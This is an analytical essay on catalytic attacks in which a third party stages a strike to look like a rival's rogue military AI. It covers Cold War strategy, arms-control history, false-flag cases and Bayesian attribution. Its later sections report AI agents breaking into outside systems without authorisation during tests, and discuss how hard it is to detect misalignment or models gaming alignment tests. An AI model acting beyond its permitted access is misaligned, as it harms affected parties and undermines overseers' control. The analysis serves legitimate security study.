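# False-flag and catalytic attacks made to look like a rival's rogue AI

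## What is a catalytic attack, and what would it mean to imitate a rogue AI?

In a catalytic attack, a third party tries to bring two other powers into conflict. During the Cold War, people feared that a smaller country might trick or drag the United States and the Soviet Union into nuclear war. With military artificial intelligence, a third party could stage an attack so that one power's AI system seemed to have struck the other without orders. The victim would then have to work out whether its rival had attacked deliberately, the rival's AI had gone rogue, or a third party had staged the attack.

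Suppose two naval powers have quarrelled for months over a strait, and a neighbouring country stands to gain from a war between them. That country builds twenty uncrewed boats with hulls that match a type one of the powers makes. One night it sends them into the other power's harbour, where they burn a fuel depot and kill forty sailors. It plants evidence so that the remains of the control software look like the first power's work and the boats seem to have ignored a signal to turn back. The accused government swears that it gave no order, and some of its own admirals begin to wonder whether their fleet software acted on its own.

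That third country is the catalyst. The power with the burning harbour is the struck state, which has to decide whom to blame, and the power across the water is the framed state. A catalyst could also be a non-state group or an independent AI, meaning an AI system that acts for itself and that nobody controls.

### The Cold War idea

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960) set out the idea in an essay called *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, which lists five ways a thermonuclear war could start. His book *On Thermonuclear War* sold 30,000 copies and, according to Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, exposed the general public to questions that only specialists and a few activists had known before.

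| Category | How the war begins |
|---|---|
| Accidental war | A false alarm, a technical fault or an unauthorised act sets off a response |
| Rationality of irrationality | Both sides commit themselves to not backing down, as in a game of chicken, and neither does |
| Calculation | A government concludes that war is its least bad option, for example because it expects an attack and wants to strike first |
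| Escalation | A crisis or a small war grows in violence or scope until it sets off one of the other reactions |
| Catalytic war | An ambitious or desperate third nation brings it about |

Kahn ordered the list by his rough guess at probability, so catalytic war comes last. He put accidental war first only because he thought the other routes were even less likely. He wrote that it would be hard to convince him that the chance of accidental war was more than 1 in 10 a year, though he also thought that 1 in 100 a year would be too high to live with for long. He warned that the categories overlap, which matters for an attack that belongs in one but is made to look like it belongs in another.

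Kahn defines catalytic war as a war between the two leading powers that a third party deliberately starts "for reasons of its own". In the version usually discussed, the world's third, fourth or fifth power gets the top two to knock each other out and so moves up two places. Kahn did not find this plausible. The risk to the instigator was so great that he could hardly imagine a government deciding on it and carrying it through. More important, he expected both superpowers to build slow-reacting forces, with many stops before a decision for all-out war. But a determined and capable enough third party might still succeed.

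Both objections depend on conditions that could change. The objection about risk assumes that the catalyst has a country to lose and a fair chance of being exposed. The objection about slow reactions predicted how two governments would build their forces, and it holds only as long as governments keep the stops that slow their reactions. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, revisits the concept on roughly these grounds, arguing that although many had considered it unworkable, changes in technology and a better understanding of human psychology make it worth another look.

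Kahn took more seriously the possibility of a desperate catalyst, a third nation with a problem that it thinks only a wider war can solve. He imagined India losing a war against China and deciding to use any means it could to bring about an American strike on China and Russia, which it thought would save it. He also imagined China, under heavy pressure over Formosa (Taiwan), telling Moscow that it would attack the United States the next day and that the Russians might as well join in, since the Americans would hit them anyway.

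In that second story, China announces what it will do and relies on Moscow's fear of American retaliation, without deceiving anyone. A catalytic war therefore does not have to involve a false flag, which is an act disguised so that someone else takes the blame. Kahn was even willing to extend the term to any nation's use of military or diplomatic power to embroil larger nations or widen a conflict. He included the First World War under that definition, which in his account Serbia and Austria set off. A definition that broad covers almost any small ally that pulls a big one into a fight. The term "catalytic attack" is narrower because it requires someone to carry out an attack with the intention of setting two others against each other.

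Kahn does not seem to have coined the phrase, since his words "as it is usually discussed" show that the idea was already in circulation by the autumn of 1960. Less than a year later, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961) remarked in *On Escalation and Deterrence* that debates on nuclear war sometimes added accidental and catalytic war "as afterthoughts". Kahn had put catalytic war last in a list, but Kobe (1962) devoted an eighteen-page article to it, *A theory of catalytic war*, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

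Kahn ranked escalation fourth among the routes to nuclear war, but Pool considered it by far the most important. He thought leaders would use strategic nuclear weapons only if they felt overwhelming danger, and that such danger would arise only within a smaller conflict. If he was right, a staged attack has little chance of succeeding in calm times and a better chance during an existing dispute.

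In chemistry, a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances and comes out unchanged. Johnson, in a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, traces the name to this picture of an agent unscathed by the process it starts. That is optimistic for a real third party, which could suffer from fallout, collapsing trade or discovery. The metaphor fits better in another way, because a chemical catalyst cannot make inert substances react. Likewise, the twenty boats in the harbour would achieve much less between two powers with no quarrel over the strait.

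### False flags, proxies and double-sided attacks

Several kinds of hidden attack resemble one another closely enough to cause confusion. They differ in who does what to whom.

| Kind of attack | Who carries it out | Who suffers it | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false flag | A state, against itself | The same state | A rival of that state |
| Catalytic attack | The catalyst | The struck state | The framed state |
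| Double-sided catalytic attack | The catalyst | Both powers | Each power blames the other |
| Proxy attack | An agent working for a sponsor | The sponsor's enemy | The agent, if the sponsor's cover holds |

In an ordinary false flag, a government stages an attack on its own people or territory as a pretext. It knows the truth and is trying to deceive its own public, its allies or the rest of the world. In a catalytic attack, the target of the deception is the government of the state that was attacked. That government does not know who attacked it and is trying to find out, so better evidence could change its response. Better evidence may embarrass a government that staged the attack itself, but will not restrain it.

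In a proxy attack, the sponsor hides its part in a real dispute by using someone else to attack its enemy, so an investigator who traces the attack to the sponsor has found a party to that dispute. A catalytic attack is meant to be traced to the framed state, which had no part in the attack. The two can be combined. In one of the fictional scenarios in the Modern War Institute article, a state hires hackers to provoke a conflict between two nuclear-armed rivals.

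The same article uses the term "double-sided catalytic attack" for the case in which the catalyst hits both powers and convinces each that the other is responsible. Each power is then both the struck state and the framed state, which makes its innocence harder to explain. In the one-sided case, the framed state has suffered nothing and has every reason to help with the investigation. In the double-sided case, each government knows that it attacked nobody and that somebody attacked it, so the other side's complaint of an attack sounds like a lie to cover a first strike. Even an honest denial makes the other government more suspicious.

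### What counts as a rogue military AI

Here, a rogue AI is a state's own AI system that takes hostile action the state did not order, whatever the reason. It could be targeting software that mistakes a fishing fleet for a landing force and opens fire, or software that attacks in pursuit of an aim its makers never intended. An independent AI, which belongs to no state, is not rogue in this sense, but it could be the catalyst that stages an attack and makes it look like the work of the framed state's rogue AI.

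An AI is rogue if it attacks without an order from its state. This test is harder to apply than it sounds, because a state can give the order in advance. Kahn's essay describes a Doomsday Machine, a computer wired to thousands of sensors across the United States and set to destroy the earth if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. If the machine fired on the fifth bomb, no human would decide anything at that moment, but the machine would not be rogue because it would be carrying out its government's earlier order. It would be rogue if it fired because of a coding error, a possibility Kahn mentions in passing.

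He then imagined a variant that would punish the Soviets for breaking any rule on a long published list. He thought it would blow up the world at the first difference of interpretation, since nobody could write such rules without ambiguity. A military AI with broad standing instructions could have the same problem. Its commanders might authorise it to "defend the strait" and be appalled by what it did to carry out that order. Their government could then say, with some honesty, that it had given the order but had not intended what the AI did.

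A rogue AI belongs under accidental war on Kahn's list, a category that covers mechanical error and unauthorised behaviour. His examples were human: a deranged pilot who decides to bomb Russia alone, and the general in the novel *Red Alert* who sets out to settle the Soviet problem by himself. An attack that imitates a rogue AI is therefore a catalytic war, the least likely item on the list, disguised as an accidental war, the most likely. Kahn also thought it very unlikely that a single rogue plane would start a war, which suggests that an attack imitating a rogue AI might fail to start one too.

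After the attack on the harbour, the struck state has three explanations to weigh.

- **The rival ordered it.** The attack is then an act of war, and any talk of a malfunction is a cover story.
- **The rival's AI did it unordered.** The rival is responsible for a dangerous machine but did not choose to attack. The urgent question is whether the system is still running and could strike again.
- **Someone else staged it.** The accused government is a victim too, and retaliating against it would give the catalyst what it wanted.

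A denial from the accused government does little to distinguish these three cases. The government would say "we gave no order" in all of them, falsely in the first and truthfully in the others. The framed state's leaders know what they ordered, but they have to search their own systems before they can rule out a rogue AI, so a hurried promise that their AI is under control may be very weak evidence. In a hybrid case, a catalyst could take over a real weapon belonging to the framed state and turn it on the struck state. The attack would still be staged, because the catalyst chose the target.

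### Attribution and signatures

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators look for signatures, traces that they take to point to a particular attacker, such as a type of hull, a coding habit, or the origin of a radio signal. In cyberspace, much of this evidence is tradecraft, the habitual tools and methods by which analysts recognise an attacker.

A signature is stronger evidence the more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the struck state initially gives a 50% chance to an ordered attack, 30% to a rogue AI and 20% to a staging. Investigators then identify the hulls as the framed state's type. The framed state's own boats would certainly have such hulls, but a catalyst could copy them nine times out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a staging falls only from 20% to about 18%. If the investigators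 had instead found a trace that a catalyst could copy just one time in twenty, it would have fallen to about 1%.

Either way, the odds of an ordered attack versus a rogue AI stay at five to three, because the same boats running the same software would leave the same wreckage whether or not an admiral had sent them. Most of the evidence that could settle this is inside the framed state, in its records of which orders went out and which software ran. Cryptographic proof of such facts, tied to particular hardware, is called attestation. Without something like it, the framed state can open its files, but the struck state can reply that somebody has edited them.

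Attribution also matters to a state that has done nothing. In one of Kahn's examples, an American submarine accidentally launches missiles at the United States, and the Soviets see the explosions. Even if they know that their own submarines are not to blame, they may doubt that Washington will wait to find that out, and may decide that holding back is too dangerous. Washington cannot be sure what Moscow has seen and may feel the same pressure. Nobody in this example is trying to cause a war, whereas a catalyst would add false evidence to a situation that was already bad, and would do so during a crisis if Pool is right about where the danger lies. Leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst of each other, as the Modern War Institute article points out, so they are less likely to insist on careful attribution.

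No attack disguised as a rival's rogue AI is publicly known, and no catalytic nuclear war has happened. The evidence therefore comes from exercises, theory, and partial analogues, such as hackers who planted another group's traces and drones that copied another state's design. The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of attack, because a fully successful catalytic attack would still be blamed on the framed state.

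## Has a third party ever set two powers against each other this way?

### The anonymous bomb

During the Cold War, people usually pictured the catalyst as a small or new nuclear power, as the Modern War Institute article notes. Strategists called the wider worry about new nuclear states the "nth-country problem". In a televised debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty nations, including China, might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. By that date, only France and China had joined the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

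Different people worried about different countries. Kahn's examples were India and China. Moscow objected for years to any arrangement that might give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons, partly because it feared that Bonn could drag its allies into a war. Some French advocates of an independent bomb saw it as an advantage that using the bomb might force the United States to fire too, and American officials disliked the French force for much the same reason. Neither the German nor the French scenario required the attacker to hide its identity. An anonymous explosion was more frightening because the victim might never learn that it had blamed the wrong country.

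In such an attack, a bomb would explode in an American port and nobody would claim responsibility. The attacker would send the bomb by ship or on a common type of aircraft, because radar might trace a missile to its launch point. In 1955 only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had the bomb, so the president's advisers would suspect the Soviet Union by elimination. During a crisis, the president might feel that waiting for proof would risk another attack.

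The spread of nuclear weapons created more potential catalysts, but it also weakened this reasoning. An unclaimed explosion has one obvious suspect when there are three nuclear powers and several when there are nine, so it became less certain that an anonymous bomb had come from the main rival. The most dangerous catalyst would have been a country that had a bomb when everyone believed it did not.

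In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), Egypt is the third party that draws the United States into war with Russia. Air & Space Forces Magazine retold the plot about a year before the imaginary war was due to happen: the Americans and British make gestures at Cairo, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. In the novel, the Egyptians fly Soviet-built bombers, which the Americans mistake for Russian ones. Somebody has to decide within minutes and decides wrongly, which fits the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that accidents lead to war only through the decisions that follow them. The magazine's writer suspected that the plot was "too easy", since it combined false alarms, misunderstandings and new nuclear powers with two large countries already planning a war.

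South Africa, the one small nuclear power that has described its plans in public, intended to reveal its weapons to a major power rather than explode one anonymously. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and since dismantled them. If the situation in southern Africa had become desperate, the government would have told a major power such as the United States about the weapons in confidence, hoping to persuade it to intervene. Like Kahn's desperate nations, South Africa wanted to pull a great power into its conflict, but it needed that power to know who held the bomb. A small arsenal is useful mainly because other governments have to take its owner into account, and a country that explodes a bomb anonymously gives up that advantage.

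### The Soviet proposal of 1970

Diplomats discussed the problem in 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union in Vienna. On 30 April the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semyonov, asked for measures to prevent accidental and unauthorised launches, and to make war less likely "through provocative attack by a third party". His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, reported in a telegram that Semyonov gave only one concrete example, a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines. The idea may have been that if a missile rose from waters both sides had agreed to leave empty, they would suspect a third party. But such a limit could also have pushed American submarines away from Soviet coasts, so the Soviet Union had an ordinary military reason to want it.

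In *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith (1970) told President Nixon on 6 May that the American delegation planned to present its views on accidents, unauthorised launches and provocative attacks the following week.

By early July Semyonov had gone further, handing Smith a note at a concert. On 9 July Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger remarked that the note seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" between the two superpowers against countries that had engaged in provocative acts. He had no great difficulty with technical arrangements for notifying each other of accidents, but he was troubled by the politics of the cooperation Moscow had in mind, which would have significantly changed international relations as they had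 developed since the war.

Dobrynin backed away at once. He said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had doubts about it himself, and that the clause would not become a sticking point. But he also indicated that Moscow's political interest was in an agreement on provocative attack, whatever the individual clauses. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless the Soviets cared more about being seen to agree with Washington on the subject than about any particular duty to act.

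At that meeting Kissinger said that Nixon had read the paper with great care and thought that something so important politically belonged at a higher level than SALT. This was not an outright refusal. On 20 July he was willing to explore a limited technical agreement on matters that concerned only the two countries, such as unauthorised missile launches or mass flights of bombers, but he wanted to separate these from issues that affected third countries, such as Semyonov's note. In practice this was the refusal, because the agreement that the two governments signed fourteen months later covered only the technical matters.

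China was probably the third country both men had in mind. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Nixon was looking for an opening to Beijing, which he visited in February 1972. The U.S. State Department's index to the published SALT documents lists three National Security Council memoranda under both "Provocative attacks" and China. A pact that looked like an alliance against Beijing would have damaged Nixon's new policy in its early stages.

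Even if relations with China had not mattered, the superpowers would have had to agree on who the catalyst was before they could punish it together. A promise of joint punishment would also have encouraged a new kind of false flag, since either superpower could have staged a provocation, blamed China and called on the other to help.

### What the 1971 agreement covers

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the narrower agreement on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the full text. Six of the agreement's nine articles are relevant to a staged attack.

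| Article | What each government promised | Limits in the case of a staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To maintain and improve, as it thinks necessary, its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons | Each government judges its own safeguards, and the other cannot inspect them |
| 2 | To notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war; the weapon's owner must try to disarm or destroy it | A framed state may know nothing to report, and the duty to disarm assumes that the weapon belongs to one of the two |
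| 3 | To notify the other immediately if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could lead to nuclear war | It helps only if somebody notices the interference |
| 4 | To give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other | A missing notice cannot distinguish a surprise attack from a third party's launch |
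| 5 | To act, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, so that the other is less likely to misread it; each may offer or request information | Neither has a duty to answer a request |
| 6 | To use mainly the hot line for urgent messages | A fast message helps only if the other side believes it |

No article of the agreement mentions an attack by a third party. The State Department's introduction lists technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident and unauthorised action as the events that might trigger a nuclear war. A catalytic attack could still count as "any other unexplained incident" under Article 2, and Article 3 fits tampering with radars or satellites quite well. But both articles require the two governments only to talk, and the agreement omits the joint action against a culprit that Semyonov had suggested. The governments also declared in the preamble that reducing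 the risk of war was "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", which looks like reassurance for Beijing and for America's allies.

Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement* (1963) traces the need for the U.S.-Soviet hot line to efforts to reduce the danger of war through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. The original cable and radio circuits gained two satellite links in 1971. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* dates the line's first use to the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and reports that Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Governments have therefore used the line for accusations as well as reassurance, and the first urgent message after a staged attack could easily be an accusation.

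The Soviets returned to the idea of joint responsibility in 1972 with a draft that Kissinger again read as an alliance against China. He negotiated it down to the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1973. Its fourth article goes beyond the 1971 text by requiring the two governments to consult urgently if relations between other countries appear to risk a nuclear war involving either of them. Kissinger doubted the result had been worth the effort. In the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the two sides agreed to run a centre in each capital, with the aim of reducing the risk of nuclear war through misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident. In the copy held by the United Nations, they also reaffirm their obligations under the 1971 agreement.

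Suppose the two naval powers quarrelling over the strait had signed the same agreement as Washington and Moscow did in 1971. Its drafters were addressing the danger they knew, so it would hardly apply to a conventional attack by an apparently runaway machine. The attack on the harbour involves no nuclear weapon and sets off no missile warning, so neither government would have to tell the other anything. Even if the framed state suspected that its own fleet software had gone wrong, it could keep quiet until the search was over without breaking the agreement.

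### Staged attacks and baited rivals

The best-known false flags of the twentieth century are poor examples of catalytic attacks, because the people who staged them belonged to one of the countries that then fought. On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-east China. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, and the army used the incident to justify seizing the city and then all of Manchuria. On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Polish saboteurs took over a German radio station at Gleiwitz, broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of a man they had murdered to serve as evidence. Germany invaded Poland the next morning, as it had already planned.

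Neither group of plotters had to trick the attacking government into wanting a war with another country. The German leadership knew the Gleiwitz attack was staged. Mukden is a less clear case, because the officers acted without orders from the cabinet in Tokyo, which at first tried to contain the fighting. If Chinese diplomats had asked on the first night whether Japan's government had ordered the attack, an honest minister would have said no, but China would have learned very little from that answer about what the army would do next.

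Exposure did not undo either operation. An international commission under Lord Lytton rejected Japan's claim of self-defence in 1932, but Japan kept Manchuria until 1945. Alfred Naujocks, who led the Gleiwitz raid, described it in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials, six years after Germany invaded Poland. A catalyst needs the secret to last much more than Japan or Germany did, because the two powers can stop fighting each other and turn on it as soon as they learn who deceived them.

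The clearest real attempt by one state to damage relations between others came in Egypt in the summer of 1954. Britain was close to agreeing to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal zone, and officers in Israeli military intelligence wanted them to stay. A cell of Egyptian Jews working for Israel planted small firebombs at a post office in Alexandria and at American libraries in Alexandria and Cairo. The planners hoped the Western powers would blame Egyptian militants and conclude that the Egyptian government could not keep order. Nobody died in the bombings. On 23 July a device caught fire in the pocket of one bomber, Philip Natanson, outside an Alexandria cinema. Police arrested him and then rounded up the network. Britain and Egypt initialled their withdrawal agreement on 27 July.

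This is the nearest match in the public record, though not a close one. Israel, as the catalyst, targeted American and Egyptian property in the hope of changing a British decision. But the planners wanted Britain to keep its garrison and were not trying to start a war between Britain and Egypt. They also meant the blame to fall on militants inside Egypt, and only indirectly on the state.

Israel's prime minister, Moshe Sharett, had not known about the operation and publicly dismissed the Egyptian charges as a libel. Defence Minister Pinhas Lavon, after whom the affair is usually named, denied having given the order, but the head of military intelligence, Binyamin Gibli, maintained that Lavon had given it. An official inquiry could not decide between them. The government had therefore sincerely denied an attack it had carried out, and it could not establish who had ordered the attack even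 with its own officers available for questioning. A state framed by an attack made to look like the work of its rogue AI would find it no easier to convince others that nobody in its chain of command had acted.

A third party can also push two rivals into a war without any disguise. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls this "bait and bleed." A state gets its rivals to fight a long war that weakens them both, while it stays out and keeps its own strength. His example is Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs so that she would be free to act. Both were at war with France within a year, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia took more of Poland. It is doubtful how much Catherine contributed to the war, since the quarrel between revolutionary France and the German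 monarchies was already serious and it was France that declared war on Austria.

Mearsheimer distinguishes baiting from "bloodletting", in which a state tries only to prolong a war already under way between its rivals. He cites Senator Harry Truman's suggestion in 1941 that the United States should help whichever of Germany and Russia was losing. Bloodletting is easier because the hardest step, starting the war, has already happened. Mearsheimer classifies the 1954 operation as bait and bleed and concludes from it that rivals are hard to trick into a war they would otherwise avoid. He has very few cases, but they fit Pool's argument about escalation, since Catherine's prodding came during a real quarrel and the Israeli firebombs went off while Britain and Egypt were settling theirs.

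A false report can provoke a government with less effort than a bombing. In December 2016 a website called AWD News published a false story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the exchange ended there. A quick check would have exposed the story, because it attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office as Israel's defence minister seven months earlier.

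The Modern War Institute article treats the episode as a modern variation on catalytic nuclear war. That comparison may assume too much intent, since nobody has shown that the website's writers wanted a conflict or expected a minister to read them. The episode does show that a senior official of a nuclear-armed state can react in public before his staff have verified a story. Israel had an easier task than a framed state would, because it could deny a statement that no Israeli official had made and had no bodies or wreckage to explain. Hackers have since planted much more careful false evidence, starting with a well-known case in 2018.

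### Why successes would be missing from the count

Known attempts by a third party to set two powers against each other are therefore few, none led to a nuclear war, and the clearest of them failed within weeks. Almost all the known plots are ones that were exposed, because historians learn of a plot when police catch someone, a participant confesses or a defeated state loses control of its archives. The known cases therefore can't show that such plots nearly always come to light.

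Suppose, with invented numbers, that states had attempted twenty catalytic attacks over a century. Investigators exposed five. Fourteen provoked nobody and passed for accidents or ordinary terrorism, and one started a small war for which everyone still blames the framed state. A historian would find five attempts, all exposed, and no successes, even though the true exposure rate was one in four.

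A bombing in 1941 suggests what the missing case might look like. On 26 June, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, unidentified aircraft bombed the Hungarian town of Kassa, now Košice in Slovakia, and killed around thirty people. The Hungarian government took the planes for Soviet ones and entered the war against the Soviet Union the next day, though historians still disagree about who flew them. Some think Soviet pilots hit the wrong town, and others suspect Germany staged the raid to bring Hungary in. If Germany did, it was already in the war and recruiting an ally, which is not quite what Kahn meant by a catalyst. Hungary's leaders may also have used the raid as an excuse for a decision they were ready to make.

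A third party's success could have stayed hidden only in a smaller conflict. Nobody could overlook a nuclear war between two powers, whoever took the blame, so the count of zero such wars is reliable. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years, since 1949. If the chance of a catalytic nuclear war had been 1% every year, the probability of getting through all 77 years without one would be 0.99^77, or about 46%. At 4% a year, it would be about 4%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 4% or more, but it barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from one a thousand times smaller. The calculation also treats every year as alike, although a third party would have had a far better chance of starting such a war in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in a quiet year.

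## Why make an attack look like a rogue AI instead of an ordered strike?

A catalyst that imitates an ordered strike has to give the framed state a believable motive. In the harbour case, investigators would ask why a government would burn one fuel depot, kill forty sailors and then not follow up. If they found no answer, they would look at who else gains from a war, and the neighbouring country would be one of the main suspects.

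An attacker who fakes a malfunction doesn't have to invent a plausible motive for the rival, because software that misread a radar echo could hit a worthless target at the worst moment for its own government. Clumsy staging is also less of a problem, because boats that behave oddly look more like faulty ones.

Blaming a rogue AI remains plausible even if the framed state denies ordering the attack. Suppose the struck state's spies listen in on the other cabinet that night and hear ministers who are plainly astonished. The recording would discredit the claim that they ordered the strike, but it would be consistent with an AI acting without orders.

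Ten years ago, a government that blamed its own software for an attack would have seemed to be making excuses, but AI systems have since attacked targets that their owners never chose. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and surprised OpenAI's officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Nobody died and no navy was involved, but a state that is attacked now has precedents for believing that a rival's AI acted without orders, which is what the catalyst wants it to believe.

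### A government that cannot vouch for its own AI

The framed state has to search its own systems before it can rule out a rogue AI. The best public evidence on how hard that is comes from AI companies, which have full access to their own models and can investigate without a rival military demanding an answer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment in the company's Claude models, meaning aims or habits that the developer did not intend. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It bases this judgement on four lines of evidence combined, any one of which alone would support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that a misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find than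 it expects.

In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

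The comparison with a navy is loose. Fleet software may be much narrower than Claude and easier to check. A navy would also have an easier question to answer, whether its system carried out one attack on one night, which logs can help answer.

Anthropic has had to answer that kind of question too. Its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, having been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a batch of transcripts the scan had missed. It then filtered about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

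The final result is reassuring, but Anthropic took about seven months to learn of the January incident, and it used Claude to look for Claude's misconduct. A framed state might have only a few days to find out what happened. Its first answer could also be wrong and look like a lie. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list which says that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. A government that changed its account of how forty sailors died would find it harder to recover than a company correcting a letter.

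An outside inspector could not easily determine whether the framed state's AI had gone rogue. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on the tests. The framed state therefore could not have a neutral laboratory certify its fleet software in a way that both sides would accept.

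### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to compare the advantages of the disguise. Suppose the attacked state starts with a 60% chance that its rival ordered the attack, 30% that the rival's AI went rogue and 10% that someone staged it. For each new piece of evidence, investigators multiply each explanation's current probability by the chance of finding that evidence if the explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

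The first piece of evidence is the accused government's denial that it ordered the strike. A government that had ordered it would deny it nine times out of ten, as would one whose AI had gone rogue, and one framed by a staged attack would always deny it. Multiplying these rates by the starting chances of 60%, 30% and 10% gives 54, 27 and 10, which add up to 91. The chance of an ordered strike therefore falls only slightly, from 60% to 54/91, or 59%.

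Next, investigators find that the framed state had no motive. They would expect this in only one out of ten ordered strikes, but in six out of ten malfunctions or staged attacks. Finally, they look for the rival's genuine command credentials, the secret digital keys that a navy's headquarters uses to prove to its boats that an order is real.

| Evidence, in order | Probability if ordered / rogue / staged | Ordered | Rogue | Staged |
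|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The rival denies it | 0.9 / 0.9 / 1 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| The rival had no motive | 0.1 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 20% | 59% | 22% |
| *Then either:* investigators find genuine credentials | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.05 | 27% | 72% | 2% |
| *Or:* investigators do not find them | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.95 | 6% | 34% | 60% |

Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

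The missing motive makes an ordered strike much less likely, but a rogue AI remains 2.7 times as likely as a staged attack. Only the credentials change that ratio much. If investigators find them, a rogue AI becomes 43 times as likely as a staged attack, and if they do not, a staged attack becomes the leading explanation.

That result depends on how rarely a catalyst could get the credentials. If it could get them half the time instead of one time in twenty, finding them would reduce the chance that the attack was staged only from 22% to 14%. Evidence can distinguish a rogue AI from a staged attack only if it is hard to fake, and many of the traces investigators collect may not be.

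The table also shows that the existence of military AI helps the catalyst, because investigators who can blame a rogue AI are less likely to suspect a third party. After the denial and the missing motive are taken into account, the chance of a staging is 22%. It would be 53% if investigators left out the rogue explanation, as they might have in 1960, and everything else stayed the same.

Finding the credentials is the best evidence against a forger, but it also raises the chance of an ordered strike from 20% to 27%, which makes the framed government look guiltier. The example leaves out the case where a catalyst has taken over a real weapon together with its keys. The most trusted evidence would then support the wrong conclusion.

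### The case against the disguise

A state that believes it was struck by accident has less reason to retaliate. Retaliation is meant to punish a decision and discourage another, and the struck state believes nobody made one. The framed state can apologise, pay compensation and recall its boats. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar reasoning in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other about accidents in the hope that a government that knew of one would not open fire.

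A catalyst that wants a war must therefore weigh how likely the struck state is to believe the story against how strongly it would react. If the struck state is three times as likely to believe the rogue story but one-fifth as likely to go to war over it, the catalyst would do better to imitate an ordered strike. Nobody has good numbers for either factor, especially for how governments would respond. But the objection seems right in the simplest case, since a catalyst that wants war at once and can supply a convincing motive for an ordered strike has little use for a rogue AI. The disguise suits a catalyst that cannot supply a motive or would settle for less than war.

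The attacker could gain a lot even if the struck state believed the attack was an accident. The struck state would probably first demand that the framed state shut down its AI forces until someone found the fault. During a dispute over a strait, the framed state might be unable to do so without giving up the strait. If it refused, it would appear to be deliberately keeping a dangerous machine running, and people in the struck state who never believed the attack was an accident would have a new argument.

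The attacked state could also try to disable the rival's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and that rivals may therefore sabotage dangerous AI projects, by means ranging from covert cyber attacks to physical strikes on data centres. Their argument concerns projects to build AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work, so a government would have to stretch it to cover the software of some uncrewed boats. Still, the wreckage in its harbour would look like proof that the rival had lost control.

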